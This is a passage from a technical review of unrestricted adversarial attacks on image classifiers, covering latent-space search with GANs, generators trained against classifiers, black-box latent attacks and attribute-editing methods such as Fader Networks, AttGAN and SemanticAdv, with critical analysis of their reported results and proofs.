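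The method produces a pair of images that a person can compare. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet classify it as a 3. The same search works on text, where words are discrete and can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can. Zhao and colleagues used a sentence generator to attack classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another. Given a premise about a man grilling, the simplest classifier correctly labeled "The man is walking his dog" as a contradiction. When the search changed this to "The man is walking by the dog", the classifier labeled the sentence as following from the premise. People judged 86% of the sentences found for the LSTM to be grammatical, and 78% of those found for the more accurate TreeLSTM.

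They also tested Google Translate in October 2017. Instead of checking a label, they searched for English sentences with two verbs whose German translations had only one. The search found "People sitting in a living room eating", whose German translation left out "eating". Several similar examples suggested that the system tended to drop English words ending in "-ing", which is a more specific hypothesis than a list of misclassified images usually leads to.

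### Starting from random numbers

Song and colleagues do without inversion. They use a class-conditional generator, request a class such as "female", and search for a latent vector whose image $f$ assigns to another class. The search starts at a random vector $z^0$ and follows gradients, so it needs white-box access. With $s$ for the requested class, $t$ for the wrong label wanted and $m$ for the length of the latent vector, it minimises $\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2$, where

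$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(t \mid G(z, s))$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\; 0\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(s \mid G(z, s))$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ falls as the target classifier becomes more confident in the wrong label. $\mathcal{L}_1$ is zero while each latent number stays within $\varepsilon$ of its starting value, and increases beyond that. Without it, every search for a given class might end at the same image. $\mathcal{L}_2$ falls as $c$, the extra classifier trained alongside the GAN, becomes more confident that the image still shows class $s$. Here $c$ is a rough substitute for a person, and Song and colleagues hope that $c$ and $f$ make different mistakes. However, they set $\lambda_2$ to zero in all their MNIST attacks, so the digit results below did not use this check.

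A variant adds a little pixel noise to the generated image:

$$G(z, s) + \varepsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a grid the size of the image, which the search adjusts together with $z$. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the noise changes no pixel value by more than $\varepsilon_{\text{attack}}$. Projected gradient descent is nearly a special case of this variant, because if a lookup table of test images replaces the generator, the search optimises only the noise.

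The best-known results concern certified defences, which are training methods that come with a proof, for many individual images, that no change within a norm bound can alter the classifier's label. Song and colleagues attacked two such MNIST classifiers, one by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang and one by Wong and Kolter. The proofs guarantee that changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, can succeed on at most 35.0% of digits for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. Song and colleagues reported that their latent search had success rates of 86.6% and 88.8%.

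Those success rates measure how often people gave the requested label to images that $f$ had already misclassified. Song and colleagues collected 1,000 such images per digit, restarting from a new random vector whenever an attempt failed, and then asked people to label them. About one image in eight was not an error of the intended kind. The rates don't show how often the search fooled the classifier, because they leave out failed attempts.

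The certificates remain valid, as Song and colleagues say, because each covers only the immediate neighbourhood of one particular image of a digit. A generated 3 that the classifier classifies as an 8 must lie outside the neighbourhood of every certified 3, since it would otherwise have been classified correctly. The result shows that those neighbourhoods cover little of the space of legible digits.

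Success varied widely by digit. Against the first defence, people confirmed 96.8% of the supposed 8s but only 48.3% of the supposed 1s. Against the second, the figures were 96.3% and 57.3%. This is probably because a 1 is a single stroke, so most changes turn it into a 7 or a scribble. An overall rate of 87% is therefore a poor guide to the rate for any one class, and a tester should have people label a sample from each.

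To compare realism, Song and colleagues raised the perturbation bound of projected gradient descent until it fooled the two certified classifiers about as often as latent search did. People then picked the perturbed digit out of a pair 92.9% of the time for one classifier and 87.6% for the other. For digits from latent search, the rates were 76.8% and 78.2%, while guessing would give 50%. The generated digits look more realistic than heavily perturbed ones, but people can still usually tell that they are fake.

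Adversarial training protected classifiers no better than certification did. Against an adversarially trained classifier that labels faces as female or male, projected gradient descent succeeded 20.5% of the time and latent search 91.1%, by the same human standard. The noise variant did slightly worse on faces, at 86.7%, but raised success on photographs of house numbers from 84.2% to 91.6%.

Most of the errors were specific to the classifier under attack. Song and colleagues took the digits that had fooled an adversarially trained network and that people had confirmed, and gave them to other classifiers. Three ordinary or adversarially trained networks labelled 92.7% to 95.1% of them correctly, and two certified networks labelled 77.1% and 84.3% correctly. This helps a tester, because a digit that other classifiers label correctly is probably legible, which puts the fault with the classifier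 that got it wrong. The errors transferred better with added noise of up to 0.3, which is no longer a small amount, and accuracy on one of the certified networks fell to 63.0%.

### Why a small latent step can change the answer

Song and colleagues explain their results by adapting the argument that small pixel changes add up. Suppose that the classifier's score, as a function of the latent vector, is roughly linear:

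$$\mathrm{score}(G(z, y)) \approx w^{\top} z + b$$

Changing every latent number by $\varepsilon$, with the same sign as its weight, raises the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. This sum grows with the number of entries in the latent vector, so many small changes can together move the score across the decision boundary.

The argument is weaker here than for pixels. A latent vector of 128 numbers has about a hundredth as many terms as an image with 12,288 pixel values, so each weight has to be much larger to give the same total. Larger weights are plausible because each latent number changes many pixels at once, but the image may then change visibly too. The argument therefore also assumes an ideal generator, which produces a legitimate image of the requested class $y$ from every $z$. With such a generator, the classifier $f$ is wrong whenever it predicts a class other than $y$.

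Song and colleagues argue that even when the generator is imperfect, the classifier is more likely to be the source of the error. They prove that for a random matrix with independent, bounded entries, a small change to the input has a limited average effect on each output, and that this limit shrinks with fewer inputs or more outputs. A generator has few inputs and thousands of outputs, and a classifier has the reverse. So a small step in latent space should affect the image less than the resulting change in the image affects the classifier's output.

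The paper describes its assumptions as strong, and two of them are doubtful. The proof assumes that entries are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a generated face are correlated. It also assumes that a small average change per pixel preserves the label, but such a change can turn a 3 into an 8 by closing two gaps. The human labels are better evidence than the proof. They support the conclusion for most digits but contradict it for about half of the 1s in one experiment.

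### Training the generator against the classifier

This search keeps the generator fixed, which limits how far it can adapt. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) instead change the generator in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. They continue training a trained class-conditional GAN with an extra loss that falls when $f$ mislabels the output. After that, nearly any random vector gives a misclassified image, so no search is needed.

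The two goals conflict. Dunn and colleagues measured the angle between the gradient that makes images more realistic and the gradient that makes $f$ err. In a GAN trained on both from the start, the two came to point in nearly opposite directions. Starting from a GAN that already produced realistic images reduced the conflict. They also replaced the sum of the losses with a product:

$$s(l_{\text{GAN}}) \cdot s(l_{\text{adv}}), \qquad s(l) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{l} & \text{if } l \le 0 \\ 2 + l & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

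The function $s$ flattens out once a loss is well below zero, so making the classifier even more wrong about an image it already misclassifies barely reduces the generator's loss. Training used the combined loss on only a random tenth of the steps and the ordinary GAN loss on the rest. Raising that fraction produces more misclassified images but makes the images less realistic.

Against Wong and Kolter's certified classifier, people gave 80% of the misclassified digits their intended label, compared with 88.8% for latent search. As a control, which most such studies lack, Dunn and colleagues also sampled the same GAN before the extra training and kept the images that $f$ mislabeled. People gave only 66% of these their intended label, so about a third of the apparent classifier errors were the generator's mistakes.

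The control also helps explain why people can recognise these digits as fake. Dunn and colleagues hid one of these digits among nine real ones, and people failed to pick it out 50% of the time. They failed 53% of the time with misclassified digits from the untouched GAN, and would fail 90% of the time with perfect fakes. Most of the lost realism therefore came from the GAN rather than the attack, so a better GAN should help both methods.

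They claim their method is 400 to 2,000 times faster than latent search, based on a count of operations. Latent search takes 100 to 500 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through two networks, while their method takes one forward pass. The count leaves out the computation needed to train the generator, as the figures for AdvGAN did.

Dunn and colleagues claim that developers can train a classifier to resist latent search, but not to resist a generator that adapts to it. They tested both on the same MNIST network. In each round of training against their own method, they reset the generator to its original state, trained it against the current classifier for 5,000 steps, added 80,000 of its images to the classifier's training data, and retrained the classifier until it classified almost all of them correctly. After 30 rounds, they could still train the generator until over 80% of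 its images fooled the classifier. By contrast, Song and colleagues' latent search became largely ineffective after 300 steps of adversarial training.

The comparison is less even than it looks, because the classifier learnt from new attack images at every step in the test of latent search, but stayed fixed in the other test while the generator took 5,000 steps to find a new weakness. Dunn and colleagues also used the attack loss on 40% of steps, four times the usual fraction, and report no human labels for the resulting images, so some of the 80% may not show the digit that the generator was asked for. Still, their explanation is sound. Once $f$ correctly classifies every image that a fixed generator can produce, latent search cannot find any more errors. That may even be an advantage for a developer who wants to repair a classifier, because the repair can be completed.

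The method also works on larger images, but visibly lowers their quality. With BigGAN, a large generator of ImageNet photographs, 40 training steps were enough to fool a classifier over 99% of the time. In the harder targeted attacks, the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality (higher is better), typically fell from about 70 to 12.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, also retrain a generator but keep its output close to what it was before. They copy a trained generator and train the copy, $G_{\text{attack}}$, to minimise a weighted sum of two losses. One falls as $f$ gives the wrong label they want. The other is

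$$\mathbb{E}_z\,\big\|G_{\text{original}}(z, y) + \rho - G_{\text{attack}}(z, y)\big\|_2$$

where $\rho$ is a small random noise. For the same $z$, the copy must therefore produce nearly the same picture as the original generator, altered just enough to be misclassified. On three adversarially trained face classifiers, AT-GAN succeeded 97.8% to 99.6% of the time, compared with 81.6% to 90.6% for Song and colleagues' attack and about 11% for projected gradient descent. It produced 1,000 digits in 0.2 seconds, whereas latent search took at least two and a half minutes.

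Wang and colleagues describe this as learning the distribution of adversarial examples, and argue that this distribution is nearly identical to that of real images. Their proof covers the limit in which the copy's changes shrink to nothing, where the attack doesn't work. One of their adversarially trained digit classifiers mislabelled 0.9% of real digits and 91.4% of those generated by AT-GAN, and two nearly identical distributions could not produce such different error rates.

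Dunn and colleagues also object that the penalty ties each output to an ordinary generated image, so the method loses much of the freedom of an unrestricted attack. They further object that AT-GAN was evaluated as if every image kept its label, with no human check. The second objection matters more to a tester, because people rejected roughly 8% to 20% of the images in the studies that did check. AT-GAN is in effect a perturbation method applied to generated pictures, so its higher success rates don't show that it finds a wider range of failures.

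### Searching with only the classifier's answers

Gradient search and generator training both need white-box access, and Zhao and colleagues' random sampling can take hundreds of thousands of queries. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) presents Latent-HSJA, a method that needs far fewer queries and uses only the classifier's top label, not its probabilities. The generator is StyleGAN2, which makes detailed faces from a latent representation of 18 rows of 512 numbers.

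The search runs in the opposite direction from Zhao and colleagues'. It starts at an image that $f$ already gives the wanted label and moves towards the image under test. To make the classifier mistake person A for person B, the attacker inverts a photograph of each, starts from B's latent vector, and moves it towards A's while the classifier continues to answer "B":

$$\min_{w_{\text{adv}}}\; \|w_{\text{src}} - w_{\text{adv}}\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(w_{\text{adv}})) = y_{\text{target}}$$

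The search follows the steps of HopSkipJump, an existing pixel attack. It uses binary search to find a point where the classifier's label changes, tries small random moves around that point, and averages the results to estimate which direction leads back into the wanted label. It then takes a step in that direction and repeats the process.

The label never changes during the search, so the success rate is always 100%, and the useful measure is how closely the final face resembles A's. A face recognition score measures this similarity, with 1 meaning the same face. On a female/male classifier, the latent search scored 0.794 after 1,000 queries, while HopSkipJump on pixels scored 0.621. After 20,000 queries, the latent search scored 0.828 and HopSkipJump scored 0.886. The latent search quickly finds a natural-looking face of roughly the right person but then improves little, whereas the pixel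 attack starts with obvious noise and keeps improving. Na and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

With permission, they also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service, which can identify over 10,000 people. Each image took about 20,000 queries, which cost about $20 at $0.001 per query. Over five random pairs of celebrities, the similarity averaged 0.694, so the faces had moved less towards the person under test than in the laboratory. Na and colleagues report no human labels and note that some results look wrong even when the latent distance is small.

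Other searches without gradients aim for variety. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) describes evolving a population of latent vectors by mutation and selection, with an explicit requirement that the misclassified images have varied characteristics. *ATLAS-AL* (2026) uses a fixed class-conditional generator, as Song and colleagues did, but tries to map whole regions of misclassified vectors instead of collecting single ones. With 650 queries, two rival methods found more misclassified points than ATLAS-AL, but those points were less spread out. Spread is a better measure than the number of points for someone who wants to know how many ways a classifier fails, though distance between latent vectors is only a proxy for difference between failures.

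### When inversion goes wrong

Errors in the inversion affect any search that starts from a photograph. The generator can produce only the kinds of faces it learnt to make, so $G(\mathrm{Inv}(x))$ may have smoother skin than $x$, a tidier background or slightly different eyes. The classifier may therefore label $G(\mathrm{Inv}(x))$ differently from $x$ before the search begins. Zhao and colleagues found that further optimising the inverter's vector improved their results. Na and colleagues, however, found that StyleGAN2 vectors fitted to one photograph by optimisation reproduced it but gave poor results when moved. They therefore used a trained encoder, a network that does the same job as Zhao and colleagues' inverter.

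Na and colleagues also require that $f(x) = f(G(\mathrm{Inv}(x)))$, and they ran their tests on 100 images that met this condition. This check is sensible, but it excludes the faces that the generator reconstructs worst. Their similarity scores also leave out inversion error, because they compare the altered face with the reconstruction rather than the photograph.

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, propose a simple correction. They generate one image from the original latent vector $z_s$ and one from the altered vector $z$, and add only the difference to the photograph:

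$$x_{\text{final}} = x + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

If $z = z_s$, the result is exactly the photograph, however poor the reconstruction. Using $G(z)$ directly, without the correction, produced blurred images with distorted colours and lost detail. The method uses an autoencoder trained on ImageNet instead of a GAN. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them.

The correction helps by changing where the search starts. Khine and colleagues also say that it doubles the number of dimensions available to the search, but their theorem proves only that the set of differences between any two generated images has at most twice as many dimensions as the latent space. In the attack, $z_s$ is fixed for each photograph and only $z$ varies, so the reachable images are a shifted copy of the generator's ordinary output, with no extra dimensions.

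The benefit is real, but the published comparison with Latent-HSJA probably overstates it. Khine and colleagues report a similarity of 0.9999 after 10,000 queries on face identification, compared with 0.811 for Latent-HSJA. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, because Khine and colleagues call their score structural similarity, while Na and colleagues used a face-recognition score. The Latent-HSJA figures also match the ones Na and colleagues published, which suggests that Khine and colleagues did not rerun the method on the same faces and classifier. LPIPS, a perceptual distance on which lower is better, gives a fairer comparison. The newer method scored 0.003 and Latent-HSJA scored 0.053. On the female/male task, Latent-HSJA had the better LPIPS after 1,000 queries and the newer method had the better LPIPS after 3,000.

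A nearly perfect similarity score also means hardly anything visible has changed. The altered face is then close to an ordinary perturbation-based adversarial example, and the tester again has nothing to describe. The correction works poorly for larger edits because it keeps the fine detail of the original photograph in place even where the face beneath has moved. Khine and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to start from a second photograph. Detail carried over from the first photograph distorted the second, so they had to subtract that detail beforehand.

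*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) also starts from a given image and uses an autoencoder, taken from the image generator Stable Diffusion. It follows the gradients of a stand-in classifier and relies on the errors to transfer to the target classifier, so it doesn't need to query the target.

### Which starting point to choose

Starting from a photograph is useful when the tester wants to explain a particular case, such as a woman whom the face classifier labels correctly but with little confidence. The search finds a nearby face that the classifier labels differently. The tester should first run $f$ on the reconstruction and discard the case if the label has already changed. The tester should then show the altered face beside the reconstruction, not the photograph, or a viewer may blame the error on a difference that came from inversion. Photographs that invert badly need another method.

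Starting from random numbers suits a search for errors that the test set doesn't contain. It avoids the inversion step, which can go wrong, and supplies unlimited faces, but neither this method nor inversion can reach the kinds of face that the generator omits. It requires a generator trained on labelled classes and people to label the images, since between a few per cent and half of them may fail this check, depending on the class. The tester can still compare a pair of images by saving $G(z^0, s)$, the image from which each search began. If $f$ labels that image correctly, the two pictures show a change that led to the error. A tester who instead trains the generator against $f$ also has to monitor the realism of its images during training.

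A tester who searches latent space doesn't control which features of the image change. A single step can alter a woman's hair, the lighting and the angle of her head at once, so the tester has to guess which change caused the error. Testing whether glasses cause errors requires a generator that can add glasses without changing the rest of the face.

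## Editing attributes by adjusting their values

A tester who wants to know whether glasses cause errors can search over the value of a glasses attribute. Joshi and colleagues keep an attribute-conditioned generator and the target classifier fixed, and change only the attribute values during the search. If the generator controls only glasses, the search adjusts a single number, and every image it produces should show the same face with or without glasses.

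### How the generators separate an attribute from the face

Few pairs of photographs differ only in whether the person wears glasses, so a generator has to learn the edit from photographs of different people. Training an autoencoder to rebuild each photograph $x$ from a latent vector and the attribute values $a$ does not teach it the edit. The encoder computes the latent vector from $x$, so the vector already contains the information about glasses. The decoder therefore learns to ignore $a$, and changing $a$ later has no effect.

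Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017), in *Fader Networks*, solve this by removing the attribute from the latent vector. A discriminator tries to predict the attributes from the vector, and the encoder learns to make it fail. With each attribute recorded as 0 or 1, the encoder and decoder together minimise

$$\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x), a) - x\|_2^2 \;-\; \lambda \log P\big(1-a \mid \mathrm{Enc}(x)\big)$$

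where $P$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the wrong attribute values. Once the vector no longer reveals whether the person wears glasses, the decoder can rebuild the photograph only by consulting $a$. A large $\lambda$ removes too much information and blurs the face, while a small one leaves the attribute values with little effect.

Mechanical Turk workers judged 45.3% of the faces with glasses added or removed to be real photographs, compared with 78.8% of faces that the network rebuilt without editing and 88.6% of actual photographs. They saw the pictures at only 64 by 64 pixels, which hides some flaws. Lample and colleagues did not test whether the edited face still looked like the same person.

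He, Zuo and colleagues (2017), in *AttGAN*, argue that removing the attribute from the latent vector is excessive, because a face's attributes are bound up with everything else about it. They leave the vector alone and check the finished image instead. Training combines three losses:

- A reconstruction loss compares the original photograph with the version that the decoder produces from the original attribute values.
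- A classification loss gives the decoder new attribute values and penalises it if a separate attribute classifier doesn't find them in the result.
- A GAN loss penalises edited images that a discriminator can distinguish from real ones.

When He and colleagues removed the GAN loss, the network returned nearly the original face plus some noise, which was enough to make the attribute classifier predict the target attribute. The generator had learnt to produce adversarial examples for the classifier it was trained with. A tester who optimises through a generator risks the same result, because a search that requires only a changed label does not favour changes that people can see.

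### The search

Joshi and colleagues use the Carlini-Wagner score difference, but optimise it over $a$ instead of over pixels. With $y$ for the correct label and $Z$ for the classifier's raw scores, the search minimises

$$L(a) = \max\Big(Z(G(x,a))_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z(G(x,a))_i,\; 0\Big)$$

(The formula printed in their paper appears to have the sign reversed.) For a classifier with two labels, $L$ is simply the correct label's lead over the wrong one. The search works as follows:

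1. Choose starting values for $a$ and generate $x' = G(x,a)$.
2. Run $f$ on $x'$, and stop if the label is wrong.
3. Otherwise compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to each attribute value, and move the values a small step in the direction that lowers $L$.
4. Return any value that has left the permitted range to the nearest limit, generate a new image, and go back to step 2.

The gradient in step 3 passes through both networks:

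$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j} = \sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_p}\,\frac{\partial x'_p}{\partial a_j}$$

For each pixel value $p$, the first factor is the classifier's sensitivity to that pixel, and the second is how much the pixel changes as attribute $j$ increases. When $j$ is glasses, a pixel on the bridge of the nose contributes a lot, and one in the background should contribute nothing. The method therefore needs white-box access to $f$ and a generator that the tester can also differentiate.

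Joshi and colleagues limit the attribute values to keep the images valid, but they don't limit how far the pixels may change. The attribute values can range from −3 to 3 for Fader Networks, well beyond the 0 and 1 used in training, and from −1 to 1 for AttGAN.

### What the edits did to accuracy

The target was the female/male classifier, a small network with three convolutional layers. Joshi and colleagues give its test accuracy as 99.7%, but their appendix gives 95.6%. The discrepancy matters little here because both figures are far above most of the results below.

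The researchers edited 500 randomly chosen test photographs and measured how many the classifier still labelled correctly. For comparison, they drew ten random sets of attribute values for each face and kept the set that gave the classifier the highest loss.

| Generator | Attributes | Accuracy after search | Accuracy after best of ten random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader, one attribute | glasses | 52% | 89% |
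| | age | 35% | 96% |
| | nose shape | 14% | 90% |
| Fader, three attributes | glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3% | 89% |
| | age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1% | 81% |
| | glasses, age, smiling | 3% | 87% |
| Fader networks in sequence | glasses, then age, then nose shape | 18% | 55.6% |
| | age, then nose shape, then eye shape | 20% | 93% |
| AttGAN | glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
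| | the same plus eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

The paper's text lists skin complexion as one of the single attributes, where the table lists nose shape. The table is probably right, because Joshi and colleagues used ready-made networks for those tests, and the copy of the Fader Networks instructions on Ecosyste.ms lists them for glasses, youth, pointy noses, narrow eyes and gender, but not for skin.

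With Fader Networks, trying ten random settings of the glasses value fools the classifier on about one face in nine, while following the gradient fools it on almost half. A tester who tried only a few random settings would have thought the classifier nearly safe. Joshi and colleagues also infer from the random samples that the generator's imperfect reconstruction rarely causes errors by itself. Running $f$ on the faces before any edit, as Na and colleagues did, would test that directly.

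In the AttGAN rows, by contrast, random sampling beat the search over five attributes. The classifier still labelled 352 of the 500 faces correctly after the search, but only 164 after ten random guesses per face. Both methods used the same generator and attributes, so the 70.4% accuracy mostly reflects a failure of the optimiser rather than the classifier's robustness. With eyebrows added as a sixth attribute, the search did better than random sampling by only five faces. It is also unclear how much of the search's 30-point improvement came from the eyebrows themselves, since a search that performed this badly on five attributes may have gained simply from having another value to adjust.

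Joshi and colleagues don't explain the failure. The search may start near the original face and get stuck as it follows the gradient, while random samples fall throughout the permitted range. The classifier's accuracy after an attack is only an upper limit on its accuracy against the worst edit. The tester should run both methods, start the gradient search from several places, and count a face as safe only if every attempt fails.

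A similar problem appears when the networks are used in sequence. Editing glasses, then age, then nose shape left the classifier's accuracy at 18%, compared with 14% for nose shape alone. With perfect reconstruction and a perfect search, editing more attributes could not raise accuracy, because the search could leave the extra ones unchanged. But each network blurs the face a little before passing it on, and Joshi and colleagues report that these images were less sharp than the others.

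They also ran the attack on a classifier that sorts faces by age. It resisted somewhat better, with accuracy between 48% and 70% after a search over one attribute and between 7% and 28% after a search over three. For driving scenes, they trained an AttGAN on time-of-day labels, and changing the time of day caused a classifier to mistake cars for trucks or traffic signs. SemanticAdv, however, had little success against face-recognition networks by adjusting attribute values alone.

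### The comparison with pixel attacks

To compare their method with attacks on pixels, Joshi and colleagues measured the largest $L_\infty$ change that their three-attribute edits had made and allowed the pixel attacks the same amount. That bound was 1.74, and the classifier's accuracy under each attack was:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 91.6% |
| Rotating and shifting the image (no pixel bound) | 41.0% |
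| Projected gradient descent | 26.2% |
| Best single-attribute edit | 14.0% |
| Best three-attribute edit | 1.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.0% |

They conclude that attribute edits outperform the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent and come close to the Carlini-Wagner attack. The comparison with the first two methods is nearly meaningless because the bound on pixel changes was so loose. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the bound of 1.74 is 87% of the full range, or about 222 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An attack within that bound could turn every photograph into the same flat grey, or fade any woman's face 87% of the way into a man's. If projected gradient descent still failed on a quarter of the faces, its settings were probably poor.

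Giving both kinds of attack the same bound is also the wrong way to compare them, because adding glasses changes a few pixels by the full amount allowed and the rest hardly at all, whereas a pixel attack may change every pixel by the full amount. The number of values each attack can adjust is a more impressive comparison. The Carlini-Wagner attack could adjust 196,608 pixel values, while the attribute search brought the classifier's accuracy down to 1% by adjusting three numbers.

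### Does adding attributes make the attack stronger?

Joshi and colleagues report in their results section that attacks on several attributes outperform attacks on one, as the Fader rows of the table show. But in their analysis section they call single-attribute attacks "more powerful". This is almost certainly a slip, because they then argue that more freedom should make an attack more effective.

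Joshi and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of the number of attributes from the face results, because they trained the three-attribute networks themselves but took the one-attribute networks from Lample and colleagues. They therefore built an artificial test, for which they shrank ten MNIST digits, one of each kind, to 10 by 10 pixels and made 500 noisy copies. A small network trained to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 reached 99.6% accuracy. They then restricted the attack to $k$ directions and varied $k$ up to 50. One type of edit added a pattern to the image, and another rescaled parts of it, which is closer to what a generator does. Accuracy fell as $k$ grew for both types, and the additive edits lowered it more at every $k$.

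A theorem gives a limit on the damage in a simpler case. Suppose that two classes of points centre on $\theta$ and $-\theta$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the classifier returns the sign of $\langle w, x\rangle$ for a weight vector $w$ of length 1. The attacker may add any combination of $k$ perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $U$, provided that no entry of $x$ changes by more than $\varepsilon$. Then the share $\beta$ of points on which some permitted edit causes an error satisfies

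$$\beta \le \exp\left(-\frac{\big(\langle w,\theta\rangle - k\,\|U\|_{\infty,1}\,\|w^{\top}U\|_\infty\,\varepsilon\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

as long as the expression inside the large brackets is not negative. $\langle w,\theta\rangle$ is the margin, the average distance of a point from the decision boundary, and the term subtracted from it is the most that the edit can take away.

The paper doesn't clearly define $\|U\|_{\infty,1}$, and more than one norm is written this way. The proof in the appendix works only if the norm is the largest sum of the absolute entries of $U^{\top}u$, over all vectors $u$ whose entries are at most 1 in absolute value. If each direction is a single pixel, this maximum is $k$.

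In an invented example, the margin is 5, the noise is 1, and 100 pixels each have weight 0.1. The attacker can change $k$ of these pixels by up to $\varepsilon = 0.2$ each. The subtracted term is then $k \times k \times 0.1 \times 0.2$, or $0.02k^2$. The true error rate is also easy to work out here, since the best attack lowers the score by exactly $0.02k$.

| $k$ | Term subtracted from the margin | Limit from the theorem | True error rate |
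|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 4 in a million | 0.3 in a million |
| 10 | 2 | 1.1% | 0.8 in a million |
| 50 | 50 | none, since the margin is only 5 | 32 in a million |

Errors do become more common as $k$ grows, but the theorem exaggerates how fast. It counts $k$ twice, once openly and once inside the norm. The proof first limits the sum of the edit's coordinates, then uses that limit for each coordinate separately and multiplies by $k$. Using the limit on the sum directly would remove the extra factor and give the correct $0.02k$. (The appendix also restates the theorem with $\sqrt{k}$, although its proof arrives at $k$.)

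Joshi and colleagues say that this analysis does not apply directly to deep networks. Even if it did, an upper limit on the damage could not prove that extra attributes increase it. The better argument is that the attacker can ignore extra attributes, so adding them cannot make the worst possible edit less damaging. A particular search may still fail to find that edit, as the AttGAN results showed.

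### Whether the faces keep their labels

All these accuracy figures are valid only if a woman with a different nose, or a different age, still looks like a woman. Joshi and colleagues do not report asking people to check this, or to check whether the edited faces look real. They do show some edited faces with severe artifacts, which the classifier labelled correctly.

The assumption is safest for glasses. *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (2020) sorts CelebA's labels by whether they seem to depend on the perceived gender of the person in the picture. It lists "young" and "pointy nose" among the labels that do, and glasses, smiling and chubbiness among those that do not. For example, men labelled young look much older than women labelled young. It puts pale skin in a separate group of attributes labelled so inconsistently that the researchers often could not tell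 the positive examples from the negative ones.

Because of such a dependence, editing one attribute with a Fader Network can also change a face's apparent gender. Suppose that annotators were more likely to call a nose pointy if it was on a woman's face. Signs of gender would then help the discriminator predict the nose label, so the encoder would learn to remove some of them from the latent vector, and the decoder would have to restore them from the nose value. Raising that value for a man's face could then make the whole face more feminine, and the classifier might be right to label it female.

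The single-attribute results fit this explanation well. Accuracy was highest for glasses, at 52%, and much lower for the two attributes whose labels depend on gender, at 35% for age and 14% for nose shape. Another possible explanation for the nose result is that some of the edits were too faint to change anyone's opinion of the face. Joshi and colleagues stopped at a value of 3, while the Fader Networks instructions use values up to 10 to show changes in age and nose shape, and warn that some edits are noticeable only at high values. If the edits were too faint, the errors are real, but "nose shape" is a poor description of what caused them.

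The 3% accuracy after edits to glasses, chubbiness and pale skin is therefore the most convincing result in the table, because none of those labels clearly depends on gender. However, these attributes may still be more common in one gender than the other in CelebA, and the generator could have learnt that association.

AttGAN offers more protection against unintended changes to gender. Gender is one of the 13 attributes it takes from CelebA's labels, so the classification loss penalises an edit that changes gender when only the moustache should change. He and colleagues judged from a few example pictures that two rival methods turned women into men when adding a moustache, while AttGAN kept the women's other features. This protection may be one reason the AttGAN attacks fooled the classifier less often than the three-attribute Fader attacks. But a moustache is itself a strong sign of gender,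 so people might well label the edited woman male no matter how well the generator preserved the rest of her face.

Other researchers who edited faces to test classifiers did ask people to rate the results. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine until the researchers corrected the direction of the edit in latent space. Because an edit may not have its intended effect, they still had five people rate each finished image for every attribute, and they used the perceived gender as the true label. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) collected nine ratings per attribute for the same reason. At the 1.2 cents per rating that the 2020 project paid, asking five people for the apparent gender of each of Joshi and colleagues' 500 edited faces would have cost $30 for each row of their table.

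## Editing attributes by blending the generator's internal features

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) also attacks a fixed network through an attribute-conditioned generator, but it blends the generator's internal features, whereas Joshi and colleagues adjusted the attribute values. It makes an edited copy of a photograph, say with blond hair, and then mixes the feature maps that represent the original and the copy inside the generator, using a separate weight for each number in the map. In the main test, on face recognition, adjusting the attribute value fooled the network 0.08% of the time, while mixing the feature maps fooled it 99% to 100% of the time. However, the errors caused by mixing feature maps are much less clearly related to hair colour.

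### How StarGAN makes the edited copy

*StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the generator that produces the edited copy. Earlier networks each turned one kind of picture into one other kind, so converting between any two of four kinds, in either direction, took twelve generators. StarGAN uses a single generator, which takes a photograph $x$ and a list of attribute values. It copies each value across its own grid the size of the photograph and stacks these grids with the colour channels.

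With $a$ for the original attribute values and $a'$ for the new ones, the generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + 10\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|x - G(G(x,a'),a)\big\|_1$$

The first two terms are a GAN loss and a classification loss, as in AttGAN. The third trains the generator to reverse its own edits. For example, after turning a woman's black hair blond, the generator receives the edited image with the label "black hair" and has to reproduce the original photograph. AttGAN's generator only had to reconstruct a photograph from its unchanged attributes.

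The first half of StarGAN, the encoder, shrinks the photograph to a quarter of its width and height while adding many channels, and the decoder enlarges it again. The network never compresses the face into a short latent vector. Choi and colleagues suspect that this is why StarGAN preserves a person's identity better than a competing model that does. SemanticAdv also has many more numbers to adjust than a short vector would provide.

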